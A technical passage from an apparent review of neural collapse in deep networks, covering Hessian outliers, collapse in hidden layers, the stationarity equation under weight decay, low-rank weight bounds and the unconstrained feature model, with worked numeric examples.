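Projection also limits how far an outlier's eigenvector can lie from the span of the class means. If an outlier has size a and its eigenvector makes an angle θ with that span, projecting out the class means leaves a largest eigenvalue of at least a·sin²θ. If an outlier 100 times as large as the edge of the bulk then falls within the bulk, sin²θ is at most 0.01, and the eigenvector lies within 6 degrees of the span. For an outlier only twice as large as the edge, the bound is 45 degrees, which is weak evidence. The attribution to the class means is therefore much better supported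 for the large outliers in the late layers than for those that have only just emerged.

Even a perfect knockout tests only the span of the class means, since any C vectors with the same span would give the same result. It therefore cannot show that each class has its own eigenvector or that the means are evenly spaced. A missing outlier is also weak evidence that class means are absent. Papyan points out that they may be present but too small to lift an eigenvalue out of the bulk, and that no separate outliers can appear when there are more classes than features.

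Papyan also writes that the class means "cause" the outliers, which is true in the arithmetical sense that one matrix is a sum of others. The knockout is done after training and doesn't change the network, so it doesn't show why the class means became large or whether the network needs them. Intervening on training can address these questions. *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback* (2025) introduces a scheme that sends errors back through low-rank matrices, which lets the researcher set the number of error directions that reach each layer.

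Garrod and Keating (2026), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, tested the eigenvectors directly. They attached four linear layers of 64 units to a ResNet-20 and trained it with squared error for 4,000 passes through the data on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. In the third linear layer, they multiplied each of the ten class means entering the layer by each of the ten leaving it, which gives 100 candidate eigenvectors for the layer's Hessian. Multiplying an eigenvector by its matrix leaves its direction unchanged, so the squared cosine between an exact eigenvector and its product with the Hessian is one. On MNIST, the squared cosine for each candidate quickly approached one.

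The layer's gradient, without the weight-decay term, supports the pairing by class. Each of the ten products of a class with itself made up about a tenth of the gradient's squared length, and the 90 mixed products contributed almost nothing. These products use the feature means of the next layer where Papyan's use error means, but the two are proportional in the idealized model from which Garrod and Keating derive the spectra. When Garrod and Keating repeated the knockouts, subtracting the class-by-label part left 10 outliers and subtracting the class part left 90. The outliers were not exactly equal, although the model predicts that they are for squared error. The results on CIFAR-10 were noisier.

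The first set-up stayed close to the model, with linear layers and an extra penalty on feature size, but ReLU layers with ordinary weight decay gave similar results on MNIST. Both versions cover a few small layers at the end of a network, so they provide no evidence about the early layers, where Papyan's evidence was weakest.

### Collapse before the last layer

Outliers show that class means are large compared with the variation in any single direction, but the total variation within classes, summed over thousands of directions, may still be greater. In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) measured this total in fully connected networks with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, convolutional networks with 20 layers, and ResNets with 18 to 50 layers. They trained the networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and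 CIFAR10 with a squared-error loss, and their standard recipe was 350 passes with λ = 0.0005.

They call a layer collapsed when the spread within classes is less than about 0.2 of the total spread. This corresponds to 0.25 on the simpler NC1 ratio, far looser than the thresholds of 0.01 to 0.1 that other researchers apply to the last layer. In each of the main networks, every layer from a certain depth onwards was collapsed, and assigning an image to the nearest class mean in that layer's features gave the same class as the network's output. The class means came close to the simplex frame only in the deepest layers. In earlier collapsed layers, their lengths and angles were still uneven, especially in the convolutional networks.

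A hidden weight matrix does not have one row per class, so NC3 needs a new definition there. Rangamani and colleagues compared the span of the centred class means entering the layer with the span of the C input directions that the weight matrix stretches most. They computed the principal angles between these two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest among the perpendicular directions that remain. If the average cosine of these angles is 1, the subspaces coincide. The alignment was strongest in the collapsed layers and far above its value at initialization. In ResNets it peaked just before each skip connection, where a block's output joins its input, and was weaker inside the blocks.

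The weights were close to low rank in the same layers. In the fully connected networks and ResNets, the top C singular values in these layers were nearly equal and much larger than the rest, while the weight matrices of earlier layers had nearly full rank. The pattern was less clear in the convolutional networks. The low-rank structure agrees with the results of Papyan, who used knockouts on weight matrices to trace their outliers to products of error means and feature means.

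Rangamani and colleagues also replaced the collapsed layers of the fully connected network with simplex frames, fixed from the start, and trained only the layers below. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, fixing layers 7 to 10 did not reduce accuracy, but also fixing any of layers 2 to 6 did. The fixed hidden matrices were frames of 1,024 vectors, one per unit, rather than ten, one per class. Such a matrix is almost the identity, with diagonal entries of 0.9995 and other entries of about −0.001. The experiment therefore shows that the later layers have little left to learn, because layers that pass their input on nearly unchanged do as well. It does not show that the low-rank weights that normally develop there are useful.

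Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto later found the same effect of depth in networks with six hidden layers, where NC1 fell with depth and, at every layer, with continued training. Their λ was fifty times smaller than that of Rangamani and colleagues, so the trend does not depend on strong weight decay. They also compared how units correlate with one another in different classes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training made the classes' correlation patterns more alike in the first four layers and less alike in the last two. The distances between these patterns remained very uneven across pairs of classes, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 times their average in the last hidden layer, whereas the class means there were approaching equal spacing.

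Nonlinear activation functions seem to matter. *Flat oceans* (2026) reports that networks 128 units wide, trained on MNIST, developed concentrated features with ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU, though the degree of concentration varied with the activation function and the layer. Control networks without a nonlinear function did not show comparable concentration. Each measurement comes from at most three runs. A purely linear network can tighten the clusters only by shrinking the directions in which images of one class differ, and in raw pixels these overlap with the directions that separate the classes. This overlap may matter more than linearity itself, since *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives equations for collapse across linear layers when the inputs are symmetric across images and classes.

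The architecture and the data also do not guarantee collapse in the hidden layers. Rangamani and colleagues searched for the training settings that best produced collapse, so their main results come from favourable settings. During the search they found two convolutional networks, one trained on CIFAR10 and one on FashionMNIST, in which the spread within classes stayed high until the last layer and the class means did not form a simplex frame, even after 600 epochs. They did not identify which conditions determined whether collapse occurred.

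## What weight decay requires of the weights when training settles

Weight decay shrinks a weight matrix slightly at every step, and the gradient of the loss adds something back. If the weights stop changing, the two effects must cancel. Let G in the update W ← W − η(G + λW) be the average gradient over the whole training set. W then stays where it is only if G + λW = 0. Since G is the average of δhᵀ over the training examples, this means that

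W = −(1/λ) · average of δhᵀ.

A setting of the weights that satisfies this equation is a stationary point. Papyan derives the equation for each layer of a fully connected network.

The equation covers the whole matrix, so none of W's random initial values remain at a stationary point. The derivation holds for any number of layers, any class balance and any differentiable loss, but it depends on the form of weight decay. Adam with coupled decay has the same stationary points as SGD because it processes G + λW as a whole. AdamW rescales G but not λW, so its stationary points are different.

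The equation is a consistency condition that links W to the errors and features that occur when the network uses W. It can't be used to compute W directly, because those errors and features depend on W and on every other layer.

The errors in the equation come from each image's true label, unlike most of the counterfactual errors in Papyan's spectra. These true-label errors are almost zero late in training, but dividing by λ compensates for their small size. With λ = 0.0005, the division multiplies the average by 2,000.

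### One product per class

The average of δhᵀ can be split by class. Within each class, it equals the outer product of the mean error and the mean feature vector, plus the covariance between errors and features, because the cross terms average to zero.

Suppose that, for one unit and one feature, two images of a class have errors −0.01 and −0.03 and feature values 1 and 3. The products of error and feature are −0.01 and −0.09, which average −0.05. The product of the means is −0.02 × 2 = −0.04, so the covariance is −0.01. If both errors were −0.02, the products would average −0.04 and the covariance would be zero, even though the feature values differ.

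With C balanced classes, the equation becomes

W = −(1/(λC)) Σ_c δ̄_c h̄_cᵀ − (1/(λC)) Σ_c Cov_c(δ, h),

where δ̄_c and h̄_c are the class means of the errors and features. The split is exact at any stationary point. The sum of products of means, the class part, has rank at most C. The sum of covariances, the remainder, can have a much higher rank.

The remainder is small whenever either the errors or the features vary little within each class. For one class, the size of the covariance is at most s_δ·s_h, where s_δ and s_h are the root-mean-square distances of the class's errors and features from their means. Before either has collapsed, there is no reason to expect the covariance to be zero, because an image that is hard for the network to classify will often have both unusual features and a larger error.

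Low-rank weights therefore don't require tight clusters in every direction. Suppose one penultimate feature varies a lot within every class but has the same mean in all of them. If the mean errors of the classes add up to zero, the class part has no component along this feature, so the classifier gives it zero weight. The errors then don't depend on it, and the remainder is zero as well. The simpler NC1 ratio would be large for such a network, even though its classifier has rank below C.

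In a hidden layer, the class part of the weights responds only to inputs along the mean features, which would explain the alignment that Rangamani and colleagues measured there.

### The last layer with three classes

Suppose that the features have collapsed, so that every image of class c has the same features μ_c, and that μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃ = 0. The network gives each image a probability of 0.99 on the correct class and 0.005 on each of the others. The errors p − y are then

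```
class 1:   −0.010    0.005    0.005
class 2:    0.005   −0.010    0.005
class 3:    0.005    0.005   −0.010
```

With λ = 0.0005, λC is 0.0015. The first row of W collects the first error of every class, multiplied by that class's features:

w₁ = −(−0.010 μ₁ + 0.005 μ₂ + 0.005 μ₃)/0.0015.

Since μ₂ + μ₃ = −μ₁, the bracket is −0.015 μ₁ and w₁ = 10 μ₁. The same holds for the other rows, so each row of the classifier is 10 times its centred class mean. This is NC3, derived from collapse, weight decay and an even spread of errors. For C classes, if the classifier puts total probability α on the wrong classes, the multiplier is α/((C − 1)λ).

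The probabilities also fix the lengths and angles of the means. An image of class 1 has the logits 10 μ₁·μ₁, 10 μ₂·μ₁ and 10 μ₃·μ₁. Softmax turns these into 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 only if the correct logit exceeds the others by ln(0.99/0.005) ≈ 5.29, so μ₁·μ₁ must exceed μ₁·μ₂ and μ₁·μ₃ by 0.529. The same argument applies to the other classes, so the means have equal lengths and equal inner products. Because the means add up to zero, each inner product is minus half the squared length, which gives a cosine of −1/2. The squared length is therefore 0.529/1.5 ≈ 0.353, so the centred features have length 0.59 and the classifier's rows have length 5.9.

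The means thus form a simplex frame, but we assumed the errors were symmetric, so the calculation doesn't explain where the frame comes from. Suppose instead that the network confuses the first two classes more often, giving images of each a probability of 0.008 of belonging to the other, while every other wrong probability is 0.002. The first row then becomes 8 μ₁ − 4 μ₂, which no longer lines up with μ₁, so tight clusters alone don't give NC3.

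The assumption that the class means add up to zero matters less. ReLU features are never negative, so their global mean cannot be zero unless every feature is zero. But each column of the error table adds up to zero, so any vector common to all the class means cancels in the sum, and the weight rows are again 10 times the centred means.

This equation alone does not determine how far training goes. The last layer would also be at a stationary point if the wrong classes received 0.1 per cent of the probability instead of 1 per cent. The multiplier would then be 1 instead of 10, the logit gap would be 7.6, and the features and the rows would both have length 2.25. Weight decay on the earlier layers determines which case occurs, because longer features usually need larger weights there.

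A related condition concerns the size of W. Multiplying each entry of G + λW = 0 by the corresponding entry of W and adding up gives

λ‖W‖² = −average of δ·z,

where z = Wh are the layer's pre-activations. The right-hand side is the rate at which the loss falls if the whole matrix grows by a given fraction. For correctly classified images this is always positive at the last layer. Weight decay stops the growth where the penalty rises as fast as the loss falls. In the example with 1 per cent, both sides equal 0.053.

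### How well trained networks satisfy the equation

Papyan tested the class part on the weights of the eight-layer networks with the same kind of knockout as for the features and errors. For each layer, Papyan computed the class part from the real errors and features, then removed all its input and output directions from the trained weight matrix. As in the earlier knockouts, the C largest singular values dropped towards the bulk, while the rest of the 150 largest barely changed. The outliers grew with depth, and on one dataset they separated from the bulk at around the third or fourth layer. Papyan attributes the largest outlier to the product of the global mean error and the global mean feature.

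The result fits the equation, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. The knockout projects on both sides of the matrix, so it reduces an outlier of size s to s·sin θ·sin φ, where θ is the angle between the outlier's output direction and the span of the mean errors, and φ is the angle between its input direction and the span of the mean features. An outlier therefore disappears if either direction lies in the right span. With θ at 3 degrees, it would shrink to a twentieth of its size even if its input direction were unrelated to the class means. The equation also predicts the size of W, including the factor 1/λ, but the projection gives the same result whatever the class part is multiplied by. Subtracting the class part would have tested the prediction more fully.

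Batch normalization raises a more serious problem. Papyan's networks apply it between each hidden weight matrix and the ReLU, but the derivation leaves it out for simplicity. Batch normalization divides each pre-activation by its spread over the batch, so scaling W up or down changes nothing downstream, including the loss. G therefore has no component along W. But the equation requires G = −λW, which lies entirely along W. The only exact solution for such a layer is W = 0, so training with weight decay cannot settle at useful weights.

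For these hidden layers, we can only make the looser argument that weight decay erases old contributions, so the weights consist of products δhᵀ that training added fairly recently. The knockout supports this, but it is weak evidence that the network had reached a stationary point.

The most direct check comes from Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. They multiply the stationarity equation by Wᵀ, which gives

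WᵀW = −(1/λ) · average of (Wᵀδ)hᵀ.

Wᵀδ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the features entering the layer. The theorem applies to any weight matrix that affects the model only through the product Wh. The left side is always symmetric, but the right side is an average of outer products, which usually isn't, so an asymmetric right side is a sign that training has not settled.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using squared error and λ = 0.0001, until the networks fitted the training data. They then correlated the entries of the two sides of their equation at each layer, averaging over five runs. At convergence, the correlation was high in all layers and generally higher than for the neural feature ansatz. The ansatz is an earlier conjecture, based on observation rather than derivation, that WᵀW is proportional to a power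 of the average outer product of the output's gradients with respect to the layer's input. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also construct training problems in which the ansatz fails almost completely while their equation still holds.

This check cannot confirm the factor 1/λ, because correlation ignores overall scale. It also misses any error in output directions that W does not use, because multiplying by Wᵀ removes it, and a low-rank W leaves many directions unused. Still, the check compares whole matrices entry by entry, which is a stricter test than checking whether a few outliers disappear.

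### Classes that have not fully collapsed

Features and errors in real networks keep some variation, so the remainder is not exactly zero. In *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) bound its effect on the rank. For a layer l and any earlier layer j, they replace each image's features at layer j with their class mean and compute the gradient of W_l from these C means alone. Each mean contributes a term of rank at most one, so this gradient has rank at most C.

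The next step is to bound the difference between the substitute and the true gradient. Each image's gradient is a function of its features at layer j, which we can expand in a Taylor series around the class mean. The first-order terms add up to zero, because deviations from a mean do. The difference is therefore of second order. It is at most M·V, where V is the average squared distance of the images from their class means at layer j, and M is the largest second derivative of a single image's gradient with respect to those features. Dividing by λ gives the theorem. At any stationary point,

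distance from W_l to the nearest matrix of rank at most C ≤ (M/λ)·V.

The theorem is slightly more general, because V is the smallest variation over all ways of sorting the examples into at most K groups, for any K. Differences in the labels count towards the distance. The classes are one way of sorting the examples, so the within-class variation is an upper limit on V when K = C. The published proof also drops a factor of two from the derivative of the penalty, which only loosens the bound.

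Because V is a squared distance, halving the spread within the classes cuts the bound to a quarter. The covariance term behaves the same way if the later layers are smooth, because it is at most the product of the spread of the errors and the spread of the features, and the errors of a class then vary in proportion to its features.

The bound holds for every earlier layer j, so the most collapsed one gives the tightest limit. If the features collapse exactly at one layer, every later weight matrix has rank at most C. The matrix that produces the collapse can still have a higher rank. This agrees with the ranks that Rangamani and colleagues measured. The bound requires only NC1, so the class means need not form a simplex frame and the weights need not line up with them.

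The theorem requires an exact stationary point and gradients that are twice differentiable in the features. ReLU is not differentiable at zero, so nearly all the measurements use networks that, strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover. M also depends on the trained weights. It covers every feature vector in the region that the training data span, and it can grow quickly with the size of the later weight matrices. Zangrando and colleagues do not compute M for any of their networks, so the theorem shows which quantities matter but not how close to rank C a particular matrix must be.

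The matrix in the three-class example has norm 10.3, so the bound is informative only if the clusters are tight enough to make M·V/λ much smaller than that. With λ = 0.0005, M·V must be well below 0.0005 × 10.3 ≈ 0.005. If M were around one, V, the average squared distance from the class means, would have to be a small fraction of 0.005, while the squared length of the centred means in this network is 0.35.

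In their main test, Zangrando and colleagues generated data from ten Gaussian clusters and trained a four-layer fully connected network on it, for each combination of λ and noise level in a grid. They then measured the share of the sum of each weight matrix's squared singular values that came from those after the tenth. At every λ, the matrices had essentially rank ten once the noise was small enough, and this share fell as λ rose.

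The inputs in this experiment were already clustered, so it tests whether tight clusters lead to low-rank weights, not whether training produces the clusters. It also measures a relative distance, whereas the theorem bounds an absolute one. W is 1/λ times a gradient, so dividing the bound by the size of W cancels the explicit factor 1/λ. The decline with λ must then come from changes in the trained network, which the theorem does not describe.

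### Training that never settles

Minibatch training does not come to rest. Each step uses the gradient of a different batch, and the weights keep moving even when the average gradient balances the decay. A weaker version of the equation survives. Adding up T updates at a constant learning rate gives

W_T − W_0 = −η Σ (G_t + λW_t).

If the weights stay bounded, the left side divided by T goes to zero as training continues. The time average of W then equals −1/λ times the time average of the minibatch gradients. But the class means may move during that time, so the averaged products can span more than C directions.

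Real training schedules are also too short for the old weights to decay away, at least at the end. With Papyan's settings and the initial learning rate of 0.1, any part of W that gradient updates don't renew halves in three or four passes through the data. Papyan later cut the rate tenfold twice, so halving takes about 350 passes in the last phase. That phase lasts only 117 passes, so roughly 80 per cent of the W it started with would remain at the end. If the errors kept shrinking during that phase, −(1/λ) times the average of δhᵀ for the final network would be smaller than the actual W. Neither Papyan's projection nor a correlation would reveal this difference in scale.

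Galanti and colleagues treat the weights as a decayed copy of older weights plus a sum of minibatch gradients. This removes the need to assume convergence, but the resulting rank bound grows with the batch size.

### Very weak and very strong decay

Without weight decay (λ = 0), the W term drops out of the equation, leaving only the condition that the average of δhᵀ is zero. Under squared error, any weights that fit the data exactly satisfy this condition. With cross-entropy and data that the network can separate, no finite weights satisfy it, because scaling up the last layer always lowers the loss.

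In principle, the full equation still applies when λ is positive but very small, but training may take far too long to satisfy it. The influence of the weights' starting values fades over a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), so cutting λ a hundredfold makes this take a hundred times longer. The bound of Zangrando and colleagues also weakens as λ falls, unless M·V falls at least as fast.

*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) trained fully connected networks to predict a number instead of a class, using SGEMM, a dataset of running times for matrix multiplication, with λ set to 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0. The part of the features that is irrelevant to the prediction, which corresponds roughly to within-class variation, shrank towards zero even with little or no weight decay, though at λ = 0.001 this also happened in earlier layers. The weights lined up with the features only at λ = 0.001. This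 is what one would expect if the alignment came from the stationarity equation and the features tightened at least partly for another reason. The lack of alignment at 0.0001 and 0.00001 is harder to interpret, because the equation applies there too. The runs may have been too short for the weights to satisfy it.

At the other extreme, strong decay can destroy the network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that higher decay gives weight matrices of lower rank, and that too much of it shrinks their norm to zero. The paper explains this through the penalty ‖W‖², which is the sum of the squared singular values. A network can lower the penalty with little increase in the loss by keeping the largest singular values and dropping the rest. When λ is too large, keeping even the largest adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss.

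### Why the features collapse is a separate question

The stationarity equation can hold for a network that has learned nothing. If every weight matrix in a network with several layers is zero, the hidden features are zero for every image, and so are the errors that reach the hidden layers. Every average of δhᵀ is then zero, as is every W, so the equation holds at every layer.

The equation also holds at stationary points where the features of each class remain scattered. The remainder is then large, and the equation shows only that W contains the covariances. The derivation of low-rank weights assumes collapse, so it cannot explain why collapse occurs.

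Weights can even have low rank without collapse. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024) considers a chain of linear layers with weight decay, fed by features that are free variables. Multiplying the stationarity equation of layer l on the left by W_lᵀ, and that of the layer before it on the right by W_{l−1}ᵀ, makes the loss terms identical. Subtracting one from the other leaves

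W_lᵀW_l = W_{l−1}W_{l−1}ᵀ.

A matrix W has the same rank as WᵀW and WWᵀ, so all the layers have the same rank. Because the last layer has C rows, that rank is at most C, however scattered the images of each class are. With ReLU between the layers, different images activate different units, so the slopes differ from image to image and the terms no longer cancel.

Proofs of collapse need another condition, usually that the network fits the training data. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) derives the form of the features at any nearly stationary point and finds that they collapse there if the loss is also small. This leaves open whether training reaches such a point. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves collapse for networks that end in several linear layers, provided that they nearly fit the labels and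 that neighbouring weight matrices nearly balance, in the sense of the equation above. At a stationary point, weight decay guarantees the balance but not the fit, since the all-zero network is perfectly balanced and does not fit the labels.

Zangrando and colleagues also ask whether fitting the data with the smallest possible weights leads to collapse. As λ tends to zero, minimizing the loss with weight decay approaches a simpler problem: fitting every label exactly with the smallest sum of squared weights. They leave the first layer out of this sum. They prove that, under certain constraints, every optimal solution has zero within-class variation in all the intermediate layers.

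The proof requires the first hidden layer to have as many units as there are training images, which would mean 50,000 units for the reduced MNIST set used in the collapse experiments. The activation functions must be invertible, which excludes ReLU. The proof also limits the size of the singular values of each layer's features and excludes solutions whose rank is lower than the number of classes. Zangrando and colleagues expect such lower-rank solutions to be exceptional.

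The experiments used ten-layer tanh networks with 200 units in each hidden layer, trained on 200 MNIST images with no weight decay on the first layer and a small extra penalty on the features. In 100 runs from different random starting points, the within-class variation in the intermediate layers consistently went to zero, and the ranks of the weight matrices ended close to ten.

Zangrando and colleagues also prove that, when every layer has as many units as there are training examples, a path leads from almost any set of weights that fits the data to a collapsed optimum without the sum of squared weights ever rising. So no barrier separates an ordinary solution from a collapsed one in this setting. But gradient descent need not follow such a path, and the theorem does not establish how long it would take to do so.

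## Theory with freely chosen features

The stationarity equation relates the weights to the features of the trained network, but many arrangements of features satisfy it. To study which arrangement is best, *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) replaces everything before the last layer with one free vector per training image. The optimizer adjusts these vectors directly, together with the classifier. Researchers call this the unconstrained feature model.

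Theorists usually justify choosing the features freely by noting that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so some setting of its weights would produce almost any features for the training images. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, also point to experiments with randomly assigned labels. Very large networks fitted these labels and showed neural collapse, even though the labels were unrelated to the images.

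### The objective

Let N be the number of training images and n = N/C the number per class. With squared error, the model minimizes

(1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Whᵢ + b − yᵢ‖² + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖²

over the classifier W, the features hᵢ and the bias b, a constant added to each logit.

Ordinary weight decay does not penalize features directly, but Zhou and colleagues argue that it still limits them, because the size of the weights bounds the size of the features when the inputs are bounded. They also cite experiments in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), where ordinary weight decay and a penalty on features performed about equally well under cross-entropy.

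The feature penalty adds up over all images, so λ_H has to be much smaller than λ_W. When Garrod and Keating added this penalty to their ResNet-20, they used λ_W = 0.0005 and λ_H = 0.0000001, a ratio of 5,000, which is the number of images per class.

### Why the optimum is collapsed and matches the classifier

Suppose that the classifier is fixed. Each image's features then appear in only one part of the objective:

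(1/2N) ‖Wh + b − y‖² + (λ_H/2)‖h‖².

Two images of the same class have the same label y, so their features solve the same problem. The penalty makes this problem strictly convex, so it has a single minimum and both images get the same features, which is NC1. The argument also works for cross-entropy.

Now write μ_c for the features of class c and w_c for its row of W, and leave out the bias for the moment. The correct logit is w_c·μ_c. A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, and the average of two numbers is at least the square root of their product. Together these facts give

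(λ_W/2)‖w_c‖² + (nλ_H/2)‖μ_c‖² ≥ √(nλ_Wλ_H) · (w_c·μ_c).

The two sides are equal only if w_c and μ_c point the same way and their penalties are equal. For example, if both penalties have the same strength, two parallel vectors of length 1 produce a logit of 1 with a total squared length of 2. Parallel vectors of lengths 2 and 0.5 produce the same logit with a total squared length of 4.25, and vectors at an angle also need a total above 2. The total penalty for a given logit is therefore smallest when the classifier row is a multiple of its class mean, which is the self-duality of NC3.

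The wrong logits should be zero, which they are if each row is perpendicular to the other classes' means. All these conditions can hold at once if there are at least C features. It remains to choose the correct logit z, which minimizes (1 − z)²/(2C) + √(nλ_Wλ_H)·z for each class. The answer is

z = 1 − √(CNλ_Wλ_H).

With ten classes, 50,000 images and the two penalties above, z is 0.995, and the classifier's rows and the class means have equal lengths. If λ_H were also 0.0005, z would fall to 0.65. When λ_Wλ_H is at least 1/(CN), the best weights and features are all zero. Zhou and colleagues prove the general theorem, including cases with a bias and with fewer features than classes.

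The same result follows from the logits as a whole. Many pairs W and H give the same table of logits WH. The pair with the smallest penalty, the minimum-norm factorization, splits the penalty on each singular value of the table equally between W and H. The total penalty is then √(λ_Wλ_H) times the sum of the table's singular values. With balanced classes, the table of labels has C equal singular values, so this penalty shrinks them all by the same amount.

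### The bias, and whether a collapsed network can fit its labels

Without a bias, the optimal class means are perpendicular and don't form a simplex frame. Subtracting their global mean gives a simplex frame, so NC2 holds for the centred means. But the classifier's rows line up with the uncentred means, so with ten classes the squared distance used to measure NC3 would be 0.10 instead of zero. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, noted that the optimal features can have a more delicate structure under squared error than under cross-entropy.

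A bias changes the optimum because it can supply the part of the logits that all classes share. With three classes and a bias of 1/3, W and the features need only produce 2/3 for the correct class and −1/3 for the others:

```
 2/3  −1/3  −1/3       1/3  1/3  1/3       1  0  0
−1/3   2/3  −1/3   +   1/3  1/3  1/3   =   0  1  0
−1/3  −1/3   2/3       1/3  1/3  1/3       0  0  1
```

The left-hand table has rank two instead of three, so it can be produced with smaller weight and feature norms. Its entries are the inner products of a simplex frame. Zhou and colleagues prove that the class means form this frame if the penalty on the bias is weak enough, which in the example above means below about 0.005. Under cross-entropy, the frame appears for any penalties that leave a nonzero solution. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a component shared by all the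 logits would increase the norms without lowering the loss.

Mixon and colleagues use squared error with a bias and no penalties. They define strong neural collapse by three conditions: the classifier's rows form a simplex frame of a particular size, each image's features equal its class's row divided by √n, and every entry of the bias is 1/C. Such a solution fits every label exactly.

Rangamani and Banburski (2022), in *Neural Collapse in Deep Homogeneous Classifiers and the role of Weight Decay*, seem to prove the opposite. Their first lemma concerns ReLU networks without biases, trained on squared error without weight decay. It states that a collapsed solution cannot fit the labels exactly and so isn't a global minimum. In such a solution, the correct logit is some number α and each wrong logit is −α/(C − 1), which gives a loss of

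½(1 − α)² + ½α²/(C − 1).

This is smallest at α = (C − 1)/C, where it equals 1/(2C) and every logit is 1/C too low. Adding the bias of Mixon and colleagues removes the error, so the two results agree.

The lemma also assumes that the global mean of the features is zero, which cannot hold in a trained ReLU network. In such a network, the shared part of the features can replace the bias, and perpendicular class means fit the labels exactly without a bias. The lemma therefore rules out a simplex frame centred on the origin but does not rule out tight clusters in general.

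Weight decay makes exact fitting impossible, as the logit of 0.995 illustrates. Rangamani and Banburski therefore assume that the network outputs 1 − ε for the correct class and ε/(C − 1) for each of the others, with the same ε for every training example. They prove that critical points with this property and nonzero weight decay satisfy NC1 to NC4. But the assumption already makes the outputs identical within each class and symmetric across classes, whereas in the model with free features that symmetry follows from minimizing the objective.

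### Whether gradient descent finds the optimum

An optimum explains little if training gets stuck elsewhere, and the objective is not convex because it contains the product of W and the features. For example, with one weight w and one feature h, the objective could be (1 − wh)²/2 + λ(w² + h²)/2, where λ = 0.01. The gradient is zero at w = h = 0, where the objective is 0.5. Moving to w = h = 0.1 lowers it to 0.490, while moving to w = 0.1 and h = −0.1 raises it to 0.510. The origin is therefore a saddle point, and a small random disturbance is enough for training to escape it.

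Zhou and colleagues prove that, with more features than classes, every critical point of the squared-error model is either a global minimum or a saddle point with a direction of downward curvature. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* proves the same for cross-entropy with weight decay. So in the model, gradient descent from a random start almost surely reaches a collapsed optimum.

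To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with squared error. NC1, NC2 and NC3 approached zero with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature, although test accuracy differed notably between the optimizers. The theorem does not cover AdamW, because its decoupled weight decay is not the gradient of a penalty in the objective. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a classifier trained with AdamW was poorly aligned.

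Two further experiments tested the optimum. Fixing the classifier as a simplex frame and reducing the number of features to C did not hurt accuracy. With fewer than C − 1 features, too few for a simplex frame, the network fitted the training data but generalized worse under squared error. Under cross-entropy, accuracy barely depended on the number of features.

Without penalties, squared error has many exact solutions, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. Mixon and colleagues ran gradient descent with three classes, three images per class and 15 features. The smaller the starting weights W and features H, the closer the result came to strong neural collapse. In the first stage of their analysis, near the origin, an approximate version of the dynamics amplifies the part of W and H that already matches and has rows adding up to zero. In the second, training converges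 to strong neural collapse if it starts exactly within that matched set and with enough independent directions. Zhou and colleagues object that practical networks start with much larger weights.

Cross-entropy without penalties has no finite optimum, so only the proportions of W and H can converge. Earlier proofs showed that these proportions satisfy the optimality conditions of a max-margin problem, but saddle points satisfy them too. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, prove convergence to collapse from a special family of starting points. The starting W and H are built from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s with perpendicular columns. The version they use exists only when C is a power of two. Softmax then leaves the singular vectors unchanged, so only C − 1 singular values evolve. If all of these start above zero, their ratios tend to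 one, and equal singular values give a simplex frame.

In a simulation with eight classes, where four singular values started at 1 and three at 0.001, the usual squared distance from collapse rose for most of the run, although the proof guarantees that it eventually vanishes. Training also slows exponentially as the logits grow, so it can stay near an uncollapsed saddle point for an arbitrarily long time. Garrod and colleagues show that small random starting values usually avoid this, because the first phase of training pushes the logits towards a simplex frame, most strongly in wide networks. In this model, then, collapse under cross-entropy does not need weight decay, but it may take far longer than any real training run. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that decay was essential in runs of practical length.

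### Several linear layers

*Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) places any number of linear layers after the free features and penalizes each layer. Under squared error, every global minimum is collapsed if the layers are wide enough and the decay is below a threshold. The class means are then perpendicular if the model has no bias and form a simplex frame if it has one. The penalty is still split equally, so with L weight matrices and the same λ for the matrices and the features, each singular value of the logit table is a product of L + 1 equal factors.

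Garrod and Keating start from this result, without a bias, and calculate what the weights must be. Let o be the output for the correct class at the optimum, which weight decay keeps slightly below one. Let m_c be the class mean entering a hidden layer and m′_c the one leaving it, both scaled to length one. Their theorem on weights gives

W = s · Σ_c m′_c m_cᵀ, with s = (1 − o) · o^(L/(L+1)) / (Cλ · n^(1/(2L+2))).

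The matrix has rank C, with C nonzero singular values all equal to s, and its singular vectors are the class means of the two adjacent layers. The simulation used four classes, 40 images per class, four weight matrices, hidden layers 65 units wide and λ = 0.00005. The formulas give o ≈ 0.9996 and s ≈ 1.45, so each hidden matrix should have four singular values of 1.45 and 61 that are zero. The output misses its target by only 0.0004, but the stationarity equation divides this error by Cλ = 0.0002, which gives weights of ordinary size.

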